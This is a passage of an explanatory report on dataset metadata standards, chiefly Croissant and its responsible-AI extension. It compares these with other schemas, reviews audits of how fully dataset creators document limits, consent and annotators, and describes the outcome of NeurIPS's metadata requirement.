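MLCommons itself has not used the property names consistently. Its documentation for its Python library lists 22 RAI properties, but only eight of their names match the specification. The mismatches include the singular "dataLimitation", "dataAnnotationDemographics" for annotator demographics, and a name for preprocessing steps that is missing an "r". This page probably reflects an early version of the library, because Croissant Baker reports only two wrong names in the files that the library writes, one with an extra capital letter and one that begins with "dataData".

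The specification's own overview of use cases shortens rai:dataAnnotationPlatform to rai:annotationPlatform. The shorter name has since spread to FAIR², another metadata specification that builds on Croissant. A program can handle these inconsistencies with a list of alternative names. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues needed a similar list for prose headings, but this one would be shorter. These errors are much easier to fix than wrong answers, since software can rename a property without any information about the dataset.

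### Free text or controlled values

The main alternative to free text is a controlled value, which a creator picks from a fixed list or enters in a fixed format such as a number, a date or true/false.

Free text is easy to supply. Croissant-RAI's designers wanted publishers to reuse their existing documentation, and a publisher with a finished dataset card can paste the card's paragraph on limitations into the matching field. Converting that paragraph to codes would take longer, and the publisher would have to learn the codes first.

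Text can also describe limitations that a committee would probably not think to include in a standard list. In the burn-scar dataset, each image should have the scar in the middle, but scars near the edge of a satellite tile are off centre. This detail is worth recording because a model trained on the images could learn that scars are usually in the middle of a picture.

The lists also leave out some fairly obvious terms. The recommended kinds of collection don't include interviews, simulations or crowdsourcing, although crowdsourcing is one of the designers' own examples of participatory data. Croissant Baker's developers write these in anyway, reasoning that "an honest term is better than a poor fit". The specification's examples of sensitive attributes omit health, politics and religion, which NeurIPS added to its version for 2026. Neither version names race or ethnicity, which DICES-350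 records. If the lists had been closed, the creator of a medical dataset would have had to choose "Others" for its most sensitive content.

Programs can filter, count and compare controlled values, which is the argument for using them. With Croissant-RAI's text fields, software can find the field where native-speaker annotators would be mentioned, but it still has to interpret the creator's wording.

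Controlled values also allow some automatic checking. If dataCollectionType had been a closed list, a validator would have rejected both entries that gave the size of the dataset. Croissant Baker now checks part of its input this way, accepting only true or false for whether a dataset contains synthetic data and stopping if it gets anything else. In earlier releases, the software treated any text as true, so a creator who put "false" in quotation marks got a file that listed the data as synthetic.

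These checks catch answers of the wrong kind but miss false answers of the right kind. The example for The Stack gives 31 December 2022 as the end of collection, but according to its own text, the creators downloaded the files between November 2021 and June 2022. A validator would accept the end date because it is a proper date. Similarly, if biases had standard codes, a validator would accept the ROOTS file even if somebody had copied the DICES codes into it.

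Language models somewhat weaken the argument for controlled values, because they can read prose. A current model should easily find the 104 in the DICES sentence, and it might well detect that the ROOTS entry doesn't fit the rest of the file. MLCommons expects AI agents to use the metadata when they search for and compare datasets. But a model can't recover information the creator left out, and reading hundreds of thousands of descriptions takes more computation than filtering on a number.

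Another option is to keep the text fields and give more guidance on filling them in. NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* gives several paragraphs of instructions for each field. Under biases, for instance, it tells authors to avoid vague statements about possible demographic bias and describe the actual distribution, such as how many annotators came from the United States, Britain and Canada. Following this advice will produce a more useful answer than the specification's one-line definition would prompt, but a hurried author can still enter one vague sentence.

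Fields don't all need the same data type. The number of labels per item should be a number. The kind of collection could be chosen from an extensible list. Limitations and social impact need prose, because the useful part of the answer is usually the explanation. Croissant-RAI uses text for nearly every field, which was a reasonable way to get a first version out quickly, but it means that programs can't rely on the answers to even the simple questions.

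### What Croissant 1.1 changes

Croissant 1.1 uses standard terms for provenance and conditions of use to put some of this information into controlled form, without changing the RAI vocabulary. When announcing the version, MLCommons (2026) argued that AI agents need metadata they can act on, for example to check automatically whether a proposed use is allowed. JoanGi explained that the RAI extension remains a machine-readable format for data cards and a place to try out new ideas.

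The difference is clearest for annotators. The designers of Croissant-RAI had always planned for metadata about individual records as well as whole datasets, but the 2024 examples put everything at the level of the dataset. With version 1.1, the creators of DICES-350 could attach a rater to every rating:

```json
{ "@id": "ratings/answer", "@type": "cr:Field", "dataType": "cr:Label",
  "annotation": {
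    "@id": "ratings/answer/rater", "@type": "cr:Field",
    "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasAttributedTo", "dataType": "prov:Person",
    "subField": [
      { "@id": "ratings/answer/rater/gender", "@type": "cr:Field",
        "equivalentProperty": "foaf:gender", "dataType": "sc:Text" } ] } }
```

The prefix "foaf" belongs to Friend of a Friend, an older vocabulary for describing people. A full version would also name the columns that hold the ratings and the raters' details. If those columns included each rater's generation, a program could count the Generation Z women, which it can't do from the sentence in rai:annotatorDemographics.

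Publishing a row of personal details for every rater reveals more about individuals than publishing totals does. The values can still be free text. In the specification's version of this example, the annotator's age is a whole number but gender is text, so one dataset might have "F" where another has "woman".

Provenance is also only partly controlled, since the description of how the data was produced is often a short label such as "Automated Labeling Process". Version 1.1 adds no structure for biases, limitations or social impact, which remain paragraphs of text in the RAI extension.

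People who need a new field have started adding their own. NeurIPS asks for a true/false property called rai:hasSyntheticData, which isn't in version 1.0 of the RAI vocabulary. Croissant Baker's developers wanted the same property but reserved the "rai:" prefix for official terms, so their program writes it as cb:hasSyntheticData. Both properties take controlled values and have the same meaning, but a program that searches for only one will miss datasets that use the other.

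## Other machine-readable schemas and translation between them

Croissant is one of several machine-readable formats for describing datasets. Software suppliers, companies that buy data, hospitals and earth scientists use others, usually because they need to record things that Croissant has no field for. The schemas differ in far more than property names, so translating a description from one to another can lose information.

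### Schemas from researchers, companies and software suppliers

DescribeML, the small formal language that Croissant-RAI's designers consulted, covers a dataset's structure, provenance and social concerns. A creator writes the description in Visual Studio Code, a code editor. According to the paper *DescribeML*, the software offers auto-completion, checks the description for errors and generates a web page from it. The project's repository page, SOM Research's *DescribeML*, offers version 1.2.1 and recommends the language to researchers who can't share their data, because a precise description helps others reproduce their experiments. Croissant suits that purpose less well, since it requires a list of files. Giner-Miguelez, who created DescribeML with Gómez and Cabot, later became a core contributor to Croissant-RAI.

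The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards in *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) for businesses deciding whether they can safely use a dataset. They cover matters such as source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and intended use. (The Data Provenance Initiative, which audits the licences of older datasets, is a separate project.) Bobbit lists the standards' baseline fields in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. Several have no counterpart among Croissant's properties, including the level of confidentiality and the places where a company processes and stores the data. A bank that must keep customer records inside one country would need to know those places before signing a contract.

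IBM helped write the standards and led the testing. Its case study, *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), describes how developers and researchers filled in the fields for several kinds of dataset and ethics specialists checked the answers. People generally had trouble because of the wording of the standards and guidance, not because they lacked expertise. One field required people to say whether the data was anonymised, which they can't do accurately without knowing various legal definitions. IBM suggested asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. The company reports that it cleared new datasets faster during the test, but it gives no figures and was changing its technology and procedures at the same time, so this is weak evidence that the standards save time.

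OASIS, an organisation that publishes open technical standards, has since taken over the work. Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat joined IBM and the Alliance in proposing the OASIS committee. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the committee aims to attach metadata to individual tables and columns as well as whole databases. Its first draft, Data Provenance Metadata 1.0, is dated 7 May 2026. The draft needed five votes for approval and received six (OASIS, 2026). OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June for public comments.

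System Package Data Exchange (SPDX) is a Linux Foundation standard for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software with their licences and known security flaws. Version 3.0 has a dataset profile, a set of fields and rules for including datasets in that list. A company could use it to find every product that depends on a particular dataset. Croissant has no equivalent, because a Croissant file describes the dataset and not the products built with it. In an SPDX example, the record for a 20-gigabyte image collection includes a standard code for its confidentiality level and a "yes" under sensitive personal information, because the images show people.

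Version 3.0 is also a draft international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it in the enquiry phase, when member bodies consider the text, and plans for it to replace the 2021 edition. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a release candidate for version 3.1, with an updated dataset profile and 76 types of relationship between items, up from 59. SPDX published the candidate for testing and warned that some features could still change or be removed.

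DCAT, the vocabulary for data catalogues, also has profiles, in which a community adds its own rules. *DCAT-US 3.0*, the profile for American government data, is general-purpose, with fields for contacts, coverage and update frequency. It accepts additional properties of any type, so an agency could add a field for annotator demographics and still have a valid file, but other catalogues couldn't interpret the field. Portals that use DCAT can also produce a second description for machine learning. CKAN does so through its DCAT extension, and MLCommons notes that Dataverse, a program for running research data repositories, has a similar add-on.

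### Biomedicine and earth science

Bridge2AI, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, includes four projects that produce biomedical data for AI. Caufield, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Standards in the Preparation of Biomedical Research Metadata*, listed the main standards the projects use:

- The intensive-care project, which combines records from 15 medical centres, extends OMOP, a data model with standard identifiers for millions of medical concepts.
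- The cell-mapping project uses RO-Crate, a format for packaging research data, with schema.org terms in JSON-LD.
- The voice project, with more than 16,000 recordings, adapted the Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS).
- The diabetes project designed its own Clinical Dataset Structure, also inspired by BIDS.

These choices mostly follow from the data. OMOP's identifiers let a researcher find every patient with a given diagnosis even if the 15 centres name it differently. Croissant 1.1 can link a column to a medical vocabulary, but somebody still has to create the vocabulary and match each hospital's terms to it. The diabetes project's metadata includes the study's clinical trial registration number, which matters to medical researchers but would not apply to a collection of film reviews.

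*A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes 25 criteria for environmental data but doesn't prescribe a schema. The criteria include numerical measures of uncertainty and of resolution in space and time. Croissant inherits properties for place and period from schema.org, but neither its core nor its RAI fields include a property for measurement error. The accuracy of the thermometers used for the New York weather readings would have to go into a text field, where a program couldn't easily use it. The 25 criteria mainly reflect the judgment of an expert group, since the accompanying survey had only ten usable responses.

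Weigel and colleagues also criticise an older checklist from the same field for its question about whether all gaps in the data have been filled. Someone training a weather model may want complete data, but training a model to fill gaps requires data with the gaps left in. Their own criterion allows gaps to be filled or left in, as long as the dataset's creators measure them and document how they handled them.

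### Three facts in three schemas

DICES-350, the set of chatbot conversations with 104 raters, shows what can go wrong in translation. Suppose its creators want to record the dataset's licence, the raters' consent and the raters' demographics in three schemas:

| Fact | Croissant with RAI fields | Data Provenance Standards 1.0.0 | SPDX 3.0 dataset profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The licence property from schema.org | Fields for licensing, usage rules and intellectual property | Two entries: the declared licence and the concluded licence |
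| Consent | No field of its own; one sentence under annotator demographics | The consent wording shown to people | No field of its own; could go in the text on data collection |
| Annotator demographics | A text field | No field of its own | No field of its own; could go in the text on data collection |

The licence can cause problems in translation, although it looks like the easiest of the three. SPDX's reference page for the profile, *Dataset*, requires both a declared licence, which is the one found with the data, and a concluded licence, which is the one the record's creator believes applies. A program translating from Croissant has only one licence. If it copies that licence into both entries, the record will wrongly imply that somebody checked it. A program translating from SPDX to Croissant has to choose between two licences that may differ.

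Translating consent records between Croissant and the Data Provenance Standards loses information in both directions. The Croissant description of DICES-350 mentions that all raters signed a form but doesn't quote it. According to the trade publication CMS Critic, version 1.0.0 of the Data Provenance Standards covers the language people saw when a company collected their personal data. A program can't reconstruct that wording from a statement that raters signed a form. In the other direction, a program would have to put the full wording in a Croissant field meant for something else. Croissant 1.1 has codes for what consent permits, such as research use only, but they don't show what people read before they agreed.

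In SPDX, the numbers of women, men and Generation Z raters could go only into the longer description of the collection process, where a reader would find them. A program translating the record back into Croissant would probably put that whole description under rai:dataCollection and leave rai:annotatorDemographics empty. Anyone who then counted empty fields would conclude that the creators had never described their raters.

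### Crosswalks and converters

A crosswalk is a table that matches the fields of one schema to those of another, and a converter is a program that applies it. In a crosswalk from Croissant-RAI to SPDX, some fields would match directly, so the text in rai:dataCollection could be copied into SPDX's dataCollectionProcess. Other conversions lose detail. Croissant's field for sensitive information might list age and gender, while the SPDX field holds a short answer such as "yes", from which nobody can recover the list. Crosswalks also need updating when a schema changes. The draft of SPDX 3.1 deprecates the property for a dataset's size in favour of a more general one, so a converter written for version 3.0 would need a change.

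Gregory (2023), in *The Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework (CDIF)*, distinguishes metadata that software can transform from metadata that may need human judgment. Units, dates, places and the names of species or chemicals are usually consistent across research fields, but definitions are harder to translate. For example, two weather services might both publish a "daily maximum temperature", but one might start the day at midnight and the other at nine in the morning. A converter that matched the columns by name would combine readings that cover different hours.

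CDIF is meant to reduce the number of crosswalks. CODATA, the data committee of the International Science Council, develops it from existing standards, including schema.org, DCAT and ODRL. NFDI's *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework (CDIF)* explains that the aim is a common language instead of a mapping between every pair of domains. Translating directly among *n* schemas, in both directions, takes *n*(*n* − 1) converters, while translating through a shared format takes 2*n*. Both approaches take six converters for three schemas, but for ten schemas direct translation takes 90 and a shared format takes 20.

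One CDIF project produced crosswalks for X-ray absorption spectroscopy, a technique for studying the atoms in a material. According to CODATA's *Mapping X-Ray Absorption Spectroscopy*, they consist of a covering document and a spreadsheet that map two community standards to CDIF. On 5 November 2026, CODATA's *CDIF Releases Initial Converters for Domain Standards* announced Python programs that convert metadata between CDIF and a range of domain standards. Each converter comes with example metadata, so developers can see what a correct result looks like.

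With a shared format, every description must be translated twice, and anything the format can't hold is lost in the first translation. CDIF 1.1 didn't yet cover provenance, but CODATA expected to add it soon, along with integration with Croissant. The working group had been studying provenance for several years, and CDIF concluded that choosing a single standard was impractical. The group is exploring a common model that people could express in PROV, schema.org or other vocabularies.

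Converters can also lose structural metadata without warning. The developers of FAIR², which builds on Croissant, found that mlcroissant ignores files labelled DataDownload, schema.org's usual type for downloads. If a file's identifier differs between the file list and the fields that use it, the library drops the link and can't load the records. The FAIR² guide warns that no validation error appears, although the library's static check is supposed to catch references to unlisted files. A converter could therefore produce a Croissant file that passes validation but doesn't work.

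### Whether competing schemas slow adoption

Competing schemas plausibly slow adoption. Describing a dataset takes work, so a publisher who can't tell which schema will last may prefer to wait. Developers also divide their effort among several mediocre editors instead of building one good one. The number of schemas is still growing. The AI Alliance, for instance, announced a draft dataset specification for its own catalogue of openly licensed data.

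The available evidence shows that inconsistent metadata creates extra work for the people who use it. IBM's staff sometimes had to verify datasets by hand even when the provenance details were complete, because suppliers used different terms and definitions. Caufield and colleagues observe that when projects invent their own standards, curators often have to reconcile them later. But neither source describes a publisher who held back metadata while waiting for one standard to prevail. Caufield and colleagues mention a simpler obstacle, that researchers may not understand the applicable standards or have the tools to use them.

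Defenders of multiple schemas argue that different disciplines need different information, and that extensions can share a base. Bridge2AI supports the first point fairly well, because its four projects share a programme and a broad goal but use different main standards. It would be hard to design one list of metadata fields for both intensive-care records and microscope images that was complete but short enough to fill in.

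The evidence for a shared base is more mixed. Croissant, RO-Crate and CDIF all use schema.org, and Croissant 1.1 took its terms for provenance and permissions from existing vocabularies. Jain and colleagues expected other groups to build domain extensions the way they had built the RAI fields. Extensions can still diverge, as rai:hasSyntheticData and cb:hasSyntheticData did, and FAIR²'s long list of compatibility rules suggests that building on Croissant takes some care.

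On the large hosting sites, where the choice of schema is already settled, Croissant's core fields are mostly filled in and its RAI fields are mostly empty. Judging by this rough comparison, competition between schemas can't explain much of the gap, because uncertainty about schemas should affect two sets of fields in the same format about equally. Competition probably matters more to organisations that have to supply several schemas at once. A hospital might need OMOP for its research partners, SPDX for a software supplier and Croissant for a machine learning conference, and its staff would have to enter some of the same facts three times.

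## What repository audits found in published datasets

The Open Data Institute reports that more than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face alone have metadata in Croissant, a format released in 2024. That number mostly reflects how many people upload data to Hugging Face, because the site writes the metadata file for them. To find out how well creators document their datasets, researchers have had to read dataset pages and papers. They found that creators usually describe what a dataset contains and what it is for, but seldom mention its limits, how the people in it consented, or any ethical review.

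### Counting Croissant files

Published counts of datasets with Croissant files don't agree. In 2024, Akhtar and colleagues reported over 400,000 across Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML. In February 2026, MLCommons put the total at 700,000, but the Open Data Institute gave a higher figure for one site alone when announcing the same version of Croissant. In October 2026, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues) reported that Hugging Face had over 500,000 public datasets, with or without a Croissant file.

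The two announcements don't give a counting method. Much of the difference between the counts is probably due to their dates. Arda and colleagues also report that Hugging Face users created more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025. At that rate, the site would grow from 700,000 datasets to 800,000 in about three months, and from 500,000 to 800,000 in about nine. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure than "several hundred thousand".

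A more exact count of Croissant files still wouldn't measure how well datasets are documented. Hugging Face creates the files even for owners who have never heard of Croissant, and it can't supply information the owners left out. *Croissant Baker* tested uploads to Hugging Face and Kaggle and found that neither generated a licence, a citation or a publication date automatically.

Many dataset owners write little or no documentation. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, downloaded all 24,065 dataset repositories that were on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. 58% had a dataset card, but almost half of those cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (31%) had any text in their cards. Eight months earlier, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) had counted 6,758 datasets on the site, of which 1,925 (28%)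 had a card with text. The number of datasets more than tripled between the two counts, while the documented share barely changed. If that share is still similar, most of the 800,000 Croissant files describe datasets whose owners wrote nothing about them.

As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of filled RAI fields on Hugging Face, Kaggle or OpenML. The main reason to think the fields are mostly empty is that the platforms generate the metadata files with tools that Arda and colleagues describe as limited to structural fields. Hugging Face's sample file for DuoRC, a dataset of questions about film plots, has no RAI values.

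A proper count would also have to cover hand-written files. According to a reply in *Generating Croissant Metadata for Custom Image Dataset*, owners can upload their own Croissant file, and the owners of CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, have uploaded one with RAI fields. The upload doesn't change the file that Hugging Face generates, so a program that read only the generated files would miss the uploaded one.

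The nearest large measurement from 2026 covers models rather than datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined software-generated lists of components for models on Hugging Face. Only 39% of the lists included information about a dataset, and fields for limitations and responsible use were among the largest gaps. Models that cited a paper did better, at 65%, than models that didn't, at 35%.

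The best evidence for datasets is older. It covers what people wrote on dataset pages and in papers, and most of the text for responsible-AI fields would have to come from those sources.

### What sites and journals ask for

Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. They chose the datasets by downloads, votes or page views, depending on what each site recorded. They read only each dataset's download page, ignoring any paper, and looked for 39 pieces of information, most taken from the datasheet questions. They marked each item as present, absent or not applicable. The study first appeared in the proceedings of a 2023 conference, so its data predates Croissant and is best treated as historical. Hugging Face grew nearly tenfold between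 the data collection and the paper.

Very few of the 100 dataset pages had more than half of the information the audit looked for. The most complete page was for a collection of over 300,000 news articles on Hugging Face. Almost every page listed tasks people had already used the data for (95%) and described what a single item was (92%). Only one page mentioned an ethical review, and only two listed uses to avoid. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information about consent. No page included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

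The four sites had fairly similar averages, but individual fields differed enormously:

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Recommended training and test splits | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| Links to papers or systems that use the data | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
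| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| People who cleaned or labelled the data | 44% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical review | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's text gives UCI 100% for statistics, but its table gives 0%, which is the figure that fits the overall average.)

Rondina and colleagues attribute this pattern to the sites' forms. Nearly every dataset includes the information its site's metadata has a field for, and almost none include information without a field. Software can fill in some fields, such as statistics and counts of missing values. A person has to choose a licence, but the gap between sites is also wide for licences.

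Academic journals seem to have a similar influence. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) studied 4,041 papers describing scientific datasets, published in *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief* between 2015 and mid-2023, using software built around a language model to identify the topics each paper covered. The journals' guidelines explicitly ask for recommended uses and a description of data collection, and each appeared in about 97% of the papers. Only 17 papers (0.42%) had a maintenance policy, such as a schedule for updates.

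Yang and colleagues compared Hugging Face, which offers a template for dataset cards, with GitHub, a code-sharing site which doesn't. On GitHub, 57% of section titles appeared on only one page, compared with 3% on Hugging Face. A section on the dataset's structure appeared in 9% of GitHub pages and 34% of Hugging Face cards. This comparison isn't quite fair, because all the GitHub pages were for datasets with a paper, which may already have explained the structure. GitHub pages were more likely to have a general description (62% compared with 46%).

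Hugging Face's template has headings for social impact, biases and other limitations, but Rondina and colleagues found information about biases or offensive content for only three of the 25 popular Hugging Face datasets. A creator can choose a licence from a menu in a few seconds, but has to think about the data before writing a paragraph on its biases, and can delete the heading instead. Most RAI fields call for that kind of paragraph, so adding them to upload forms would probably help, though less than the 100% figures in the table might suggest.

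Rondina and colleagues did not test the forms directly. They removed duplicates and never compared the same dataset on two sites, so some of the differences may be due to the kinds of dataset each site attracts.

### What creators write about limits and harms

Yang and colleagues found that the 100 most downloaded dataset cards devoted 2.1% of their text to "Considerations for Using the Data", the part of the template that covers social impact, biases and limitations. The general description took up 36.2% and the dataset's structure 33.6%.

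The paper's discussion section wrongly treats the 2.1% as a share of cards, giving the proportion with the section as about 2%. Of those 100 cards, 86 had text in all five sections of the template, including this one. An appendix gives a rate of 8% for Hugging Face cards in general, and another appendix table puts overall adherence to the template at 29%. If adherence there also means having all five sections, the two tables must use different counting methods, because any card with all five sections has this one. The true share of cards is therefore uncertain, but low on either count.

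When people wrote the section, it averaged 98 words. Some of the content is specific enough to be useful, such as a warning that women make up less than half of the speakers for most of the languages in a set of recordings.

Scientists outside machine learning were no more forthcoming. Only 8% of the papers that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues examined explained the limits of the data, meaning uses to avoid or situations to which results might not carry over. That share rose from 3% of papers published in 2016 to 12% in 2022. Among papers describing datasets about people, only 12% discussed social concerns such as bias or privacy.

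One of the exceptions, a dataset of arm movements, shows what is lost when authors leave out limitations. Some of the participants had had an amputation. According to the dataset's paper, two of them wore fewer electrodes because there wasn't enough space, and three stopped early because of fatigue or pain. Someone with only the files could see that some recordings were short, but would have to guess why.

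Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a topic as present however little a paper said about it, so these percentages are generous in that respect. They are also lower than those for papers about popular machine learning datasets. Arda and colleagues found that more than 90% of those papers state some limitations. The two studies used different definitions and examined different papers, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

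*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined papers from the conference's dataset track, whose authors should be best at managing datasets. It covered all 158 dataset papers from 2021 and 2022 and a random 80 of the 193 from 2023, before NeurIPS required Croissant files. Two of the review's authors labelled the papers by hand.

Only 96 of the 238 papers (40%) discussed ethics, potential harms or broader impacts in the paper or its supplements. These discussions were mostly about privacy, unrepresentative samples and the risk of misuse. The share of papers with a datasheet rose from 48% in 2021 to 62% in 2022, then fell to 53% in 2023. Wu and colleagues didn't count datasheets published elsewhere, such as on the hosting site, so the real figures may be higher. The figures show no sign of steady growth, even though the format had been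 available since 2018.

The NeurIPS sample also shows how much an audit of hosting sites can miss. Only 20 of the papers had their data on Hugging Face and eight on Kaggle. Personal or laboratory websites were the most common choice, with 44 papers, followed by Google Drive, with 32. Cloud drives and most personal websites have no metadata form to fill in, and none of them would have generated a Croissant file.

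### Who labelled the data

Dataset creators are better at reporting that people labelled the data than at describing those people. Of the 238 NeurIPS papers, 91 involved human annotators, and Wu and colleagues could usually tell whether these were crowdworkers, experts or the authors themselves. But 13 of the 41 papers that used crowdworkers didn't name the platform, so readers can't look into the working conditions.

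Hugging Face's 44% in the table above is also less impressive than it looks, because Rondina and colleagues attribute much of it to dataset card tags, which give only some indication of who did the work.

*AdaQE-CG* (2026) scored the completeness of Hugging Face data cards and found that datasets with crowdsourced annotation tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.384). These are the datasets for which readers most need to know about the annotators. The paper suggests that crowdsourced projects are hard to coordinate and lack central oversight, which is plausible but untested.

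In *VIDS*, Muthu and Shalen (2026) assessed four widely used public medical imaging datasets: LIDC-IDRI (chest CT scans), BraTS (brain MRI scans), CheXpert (chest X-rays) and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which covers ten tasks. They scored each on 22 points, giving half a point for information that existed but that software couldn't easily read. Scores ranged from 20% for CheXpert to 39% for BraTS, with an average of 29%. The average for provenance was 8%, based on whether the datasets recorded the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date, and whether anybody reviewed the work.

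The 29% isn't a fair grade for the datasets, because Muthu and Shalen derived the 22 points from VIDS, a new standard they are proposing. One point is for a marker file that identifies the dataset's format, and others are for arranging folders by patient and by session. A dataset built to the standard scores 100% by design, while older datasets lose points for not following rules that didn't exist when they were made.

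The provenance score is more interesting, since most people would want to know who outlined a tumour, but two of the low marks need explaining. LIDC-IDRI got one point out of five because its files keep the radiologists anonymous and don't give a date or tool for each annotation. Its original paper does describe how four radiologists marked each scan. CheXpert got zero, but software extracted its labels from written radiology reports, so an annotator's medical credentials don't really apply. Rondina and colleagues could mark a question as not applicable, whereas VIDS has no such option. The 8% comes from only four datasets, so it is an illustration and not an estimate for medical imaging as a whole.

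### Accuracy and causes

All of these audits mainly checked whether information was present. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) also checked whether licence information was correct, by having legal and machine learning experts trace more than 1,800 text datasets and comparing the results with popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and had an error rate of over 50%.

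Rondina and colleagues, by contrast, found a licence or terms of use for 79% of their datasets. A higher rate is to be expected, because they picked the most popular datasets on each site. They also had no reason to check whether the licence on the page was the correct one, so some of those they counted may well be wrong.

The number of datasets that appear to lack a licence also depends on where an auditor looks. Wu and colleagues checked the paper, its supplements and the hosting site for each of the 238 NeurIPS datasets and found no explicit licence for 36. Explicit licences were usually in the appendix or supplements (160 papers), sometimes in the main text (54), and only occasionally on the hosting site (16). Someone who checked only the hosting sites would have concluded that far more of these datasets had no licence.

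A licence is about the easiest piece of contextual metadata to verify, because an original document often exists. An auditor checking a statement about annotators' pay or a dataset's biases often has no more information than a validator does.

Audits provide even weaker evidence about causes. In March 2023, the 31% of Hugging Face datasets with documentation accounted for 95% of downloads. Popular datasets also had more complete cards, with all five sections present in 86% of the top 100 but only 8% of those with no downloads. *AdaQE-CG* again found a link between popularity and completeness in 2026. Good documentation may attract users, but a large organisation may also have both a well-known name and staff to write the card. Industry organisations followed the template in 34% of their cards, compared with 16% for individual academics. Creators may also improve a card once people start using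 the data and asking questions.

Yang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the usage instructions in a dataset card. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's download ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. They then deleted the instructions from 567 cards and ran the model again. The average prediction fell from 0.392 to 0.373, which the paper presents as a 1.85% drop in downloads. But the experiment measured only predictions, and the model may only have learned that popular datasets tend to have instructions, which was already clear. In an appendix, they suggest a randomised trial in which researchers would add instructions to some cards and not others, which would be a much better test.

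Of the 24,065 datasets, 82 accounted for 80% of all downloads, so a team adding missing metadata would reach most users by documenting those 82 properly. The Rondina audit suggests there would be plenty to add, since even popular datasets rarely mentioned consent, ethical review or uses to avoid.

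## What happened when NeurIPS required the metadata

NeurIPS offers a better test than the audits, which couldn't show whether dataset creators would fill in more fields if required to. Its track for dataset papers has tightened its rules twice. In 2025, the organisers made Croissant's core fields compulsory and left the RAI fields optional. Most authors supplied the core fields, but very few filled in the RAI fields. In 2026, the organisers made a short list of RAI fields compulsory too, but they don't seem to have published figures on how authors responded.

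### The 2025 rule

The Datasets and Benchmarks track started in 2021. It received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). Reviewers had no consistent way to judge the datasets, so in 2024 the chairs encouraged authors to submit a Croissant file. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues admit in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* (2025) that the tools were at an early stage and that many authors found the process burdensome.

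A year later, Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse could all generate a Croissant file, and the chairs decided to require one. Authors could use one of those sites or host the data themselves and write their own file. NeurIPS also gave authors a validator, but that year's version didn't check for responsible-AI fields.

### What authors submitted

In December 2025, NeurIPS reported that the licence was missing in 11.9% of cases, the description in 4.9%, the web address in 3.5% and the name in fewer than 1%. It isn't clear what these are percentages of, because the organisers mention accepted papers and gaps in initial submissions in the same sentence and don't give the number of files they checked. They also report only that "the majority" of accepted papers included the required metadata, even though the file was compulsory. This may be partly because 16% of accepted papers didn't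 introduce a new dataset.

For the RAI fields, the organisers describe adoption as minimal and give no number at all.

The 2025 figures can't show whether authors filled in the core fields more often than the RAI fields because the core fields were compulsory and the RAI fields optional, or because the core fields were easier. More than 80% of accepted papers had their data on the four sites that generate the core fields automatically, and none of those sites generates the RAI fields. The differences among the core fields suggest that ease mattered a lot. A dataset has a name and a web address as soon as somebody uploads it, but a person has to choose the licence, and the licence was the core field most often missing.

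The licence is also the best evidence that the rule itself had some effect. Before the rule, 15% of the papers from this track that Wu and colleagues reviewed had no explicit licence, which isn't far from 11.9%, given how differently the two counts were probably made. The bigger change is in where authors put the licence, which used to be mostly in an appendix but in 2025 was mostly in a field that a program can search. The rule seems to have made existing information easier to find more than it produced new information.

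*Croissant Baker* reports one small check on the accuracy of the 2025 files. It compares its program's output with the files that authors had submitted for 25 of the datasets. The data types agreed for 97.9% of the 235 fields that appeared in both. This is reassuring about column types, but not about licences or descriptions.

### What authors and reviewers thought of it

After announcing its decisions, NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. Of the authors, 82% had a smooth experience with hosting and 16% had difficulties. The common problems were datasets of a terabyte or more, the hosting sites' limits on request rates, and site instability near the deadline. Automatic Croissant generation also failed for some authors with complex datasets. Overall, 63% rated the hosting and metadata requirements as effective or very effective in improving quality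 standards, and 16% were neutral.

The organisers also used the Croissant files to generate a report on each dataset for its reviewers. Of the reviewers who replied, 69% found these reports useful or very useful, although several wanted them shorter. Most (77%) found the datasets easy to access, while about 10% had trouble, mostly with broken links and very large files. Another 11% judged the submission from the paper alone.

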